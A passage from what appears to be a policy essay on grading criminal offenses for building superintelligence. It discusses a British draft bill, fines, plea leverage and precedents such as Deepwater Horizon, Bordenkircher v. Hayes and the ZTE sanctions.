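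| Recklessness, for the finished system | As for purpose | Guilty when the system exists, if the risk was unjustifiable | Not guilty, if jurors believe it | Not guilty |
| Recklessness, for endangerment | Guilty once the run starts, if the risk is substantial | Guilty once the run starts, if the risk is unjustifiable | Not guilty, if jurors believe it | Not guilty |
| Negligence | As for purpose | Guilty when the system exists, if the risk was unjustifiable | Guilty when the system exists, if its failure to see the risk was a gross deviation | Probably not guilty |
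| Strict liability with due diligence, for the finished system | As for purpose | Guilty when the system exists, unless it proves reasonable care | Guilty when the system exists | Not guilty, if it proves its care |
| Strict liability with due diligence, for a run without a charter | Guilty when the run passes the limit | Guilty when the run passes the limit | Guilty when the run passes the limit | Not guilty |

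### The grades in the British draft

ControlAI's draft already has several levels of penalty, from civil penalties for cloud companies that fail to keep required records up to life in prison for the main offenses. The civil penalty must reflect how much the failure could foreseeably have contributed to superintelligence.

The draft also lets the Home Secretary issue a suspension notice to a developer that has broken the rules or is likely to, if continuing the work creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice can stop a run before anybody decides which offense to charge. American pollution law can be slower, according to the text on govinfo. When a company breaches a state-issued permit, the EPA can notify the company and the state and then wait thirty days before stepping in, by which time B's run would be far past the limit.

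The penalties in the British draft do not rise steadily with culpability. The maximum sentence is life both for people who intended to build superintelligence and for people who merely failed to consider the risk properly. The offense of ignoring precautions has only one grade, so a company that deliberately switched off its data filter commits the same offense as one that forgot to update it. Prosecutors who thought a fine was too lenient for the first company would have to charge it with reckless disregard, which carries a maximum of life, because the draft has no offense in between. Parliament could add a crime of knowingly breaching the precautions, punishable by a few years in prison.

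The draft also has no size limit on training runs. It requires cloud companies to record who uses their computing, but a developer commits no offense merely by using a lot of it. Adding a limit would give prosecutors an offense they could prove without knowing what anyone at the company intended.

### Prosecutors may settle for the lowest offense

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed eleven workers. Prosecutors charged the two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter and with negligent discharge under the Clean Water Act. A judge dismissed some of the manslaughter counts, and in 2015 prosecutors dropped the rest. One supervisor pleaded guilty to the pollution misdemeanor and got ten months of probation. A jury acquitted the other of the same misdemeanor.

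The manslaughter case had collapsed for reasons unrelated to the misdemeanor charge, and without that charge neither man would have been convicted. The case is therefore poor evidence that an easy charge tempts prosecutors away from the serious one, though critics of grading could cite it that way. A minor charge also helps more against an AI developer than against an oil company, because officials can bring it before a disaster and the court can take the model away.

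A bigger worry is that companies will treat a small fine as a business expense. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Senate bill would fine developers $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without first complying with a federal evaluation program, according to Reason (2025). That comes to $365 million a year, or less than 4% of a $10 billion annual computing budget. A fine of 10% of turnover, as in the British draft's main offenses, is much harder to absorb. Congress could also require courts to order the model's destruction after any conviction, so that a company could not plead guilty to the lowest offense and keep the model.

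### Overlapping offenses give prosecutors leverage

About 90% of federal defendants pleaded guilty in fiscal year 2022 and only about 2% went to trial, according to the Pew Research Center. A prosecutor who can choose among several charges has a strong position in plea negotiations. Paul Hayes, a Kentucky man accused of forging a check for $88.30, turned down an offer of five years. The prosecutor then carried out his threat to charge Hayes as a habitual criminal, and Hayes received a life sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978).

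An innocent developer might also accept a plea deal. If D's executive has a 10% chance of conviction on a charge that would probably bring ten years in prison, his expected sentence at trial is one year, and an offer of probation looks attractive. If the most serious plausible charge would bring only two years, his expected sentence is about ten weeks, and he has much less reason to plead guilty to something he did not do.

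Legislators can limit this leverage by keeping the gaps between sentences modest and requiring proof of an extra fact for each heavier charge. Federal law does not guarantee that extra fact. In *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), two statutes punished the same gun offense with maximums of two and five years, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors choose either one. The law should also prevent multiple convictions for a single training run. Section 1.07 of the *Model Penal Code* bars a second conviction when one offense differs from the other only in requiring a lesser mental state or a less serious risk. The federal test is narrower and treats two offenses as separate if each requires a fact that the other does not. Training without a charter and reckless endangerment would be separate under that test, so Congress would have to specify that a court can punish only the graver one.

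Some leverage is useful, though, because the hardest thing to prove in most of these cases is what the executive knew, and the best witnesses are the engineers who briefed him. An engineer facing a minor charge of her own has a reason to testify. She is also the person least able to resist pressure, since she may not have the company's lawyers behind her. A judge should therefore review any deal that requires her testimony and ask how she reached it.

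### Fines may miss the people who decide

BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes over the Deepwater Horizon disaster and agreed to pay $4 billion, but nobody went to prison. Shareholders bear most of such a fine. Even the "corporate death penalty" in the American bill could leave executives free to hire their old staff at a new company.

The Clean Water Act's criminal provisions apply to "responsible corporate officers" as well as to companies, and prosecutors have sometimes won long sentences against owners under similar laws. Allan Elias, who ran a fertilizer business in Idaho, sent workers without protective equipment into a tank containing cyanide sludge. One of them, aged 20, suffered permanent brain damage. Elias was convicted of knowing endangerment under the federal hazardous waste statute and sentenced to 17 years. The case was unusually clear because he gave the order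 himself. A superintelligence law could create similar evidence by requiring a named executive to approve each large run and sign the risk estimate.

Regulators can also reach executives without a criminal trial. The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE admitted illegal exports to Iran in 2017 and promised to discipline the employees involved, but then paid most of them their bonuses. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, which had to stop its main operations within weeks. To get the ban lifted, ZTE paid another $1 billion and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. A department that issues charters for AI development could make similar demands and refuse a charter to any company that hired the people responsible for an earlier breach.
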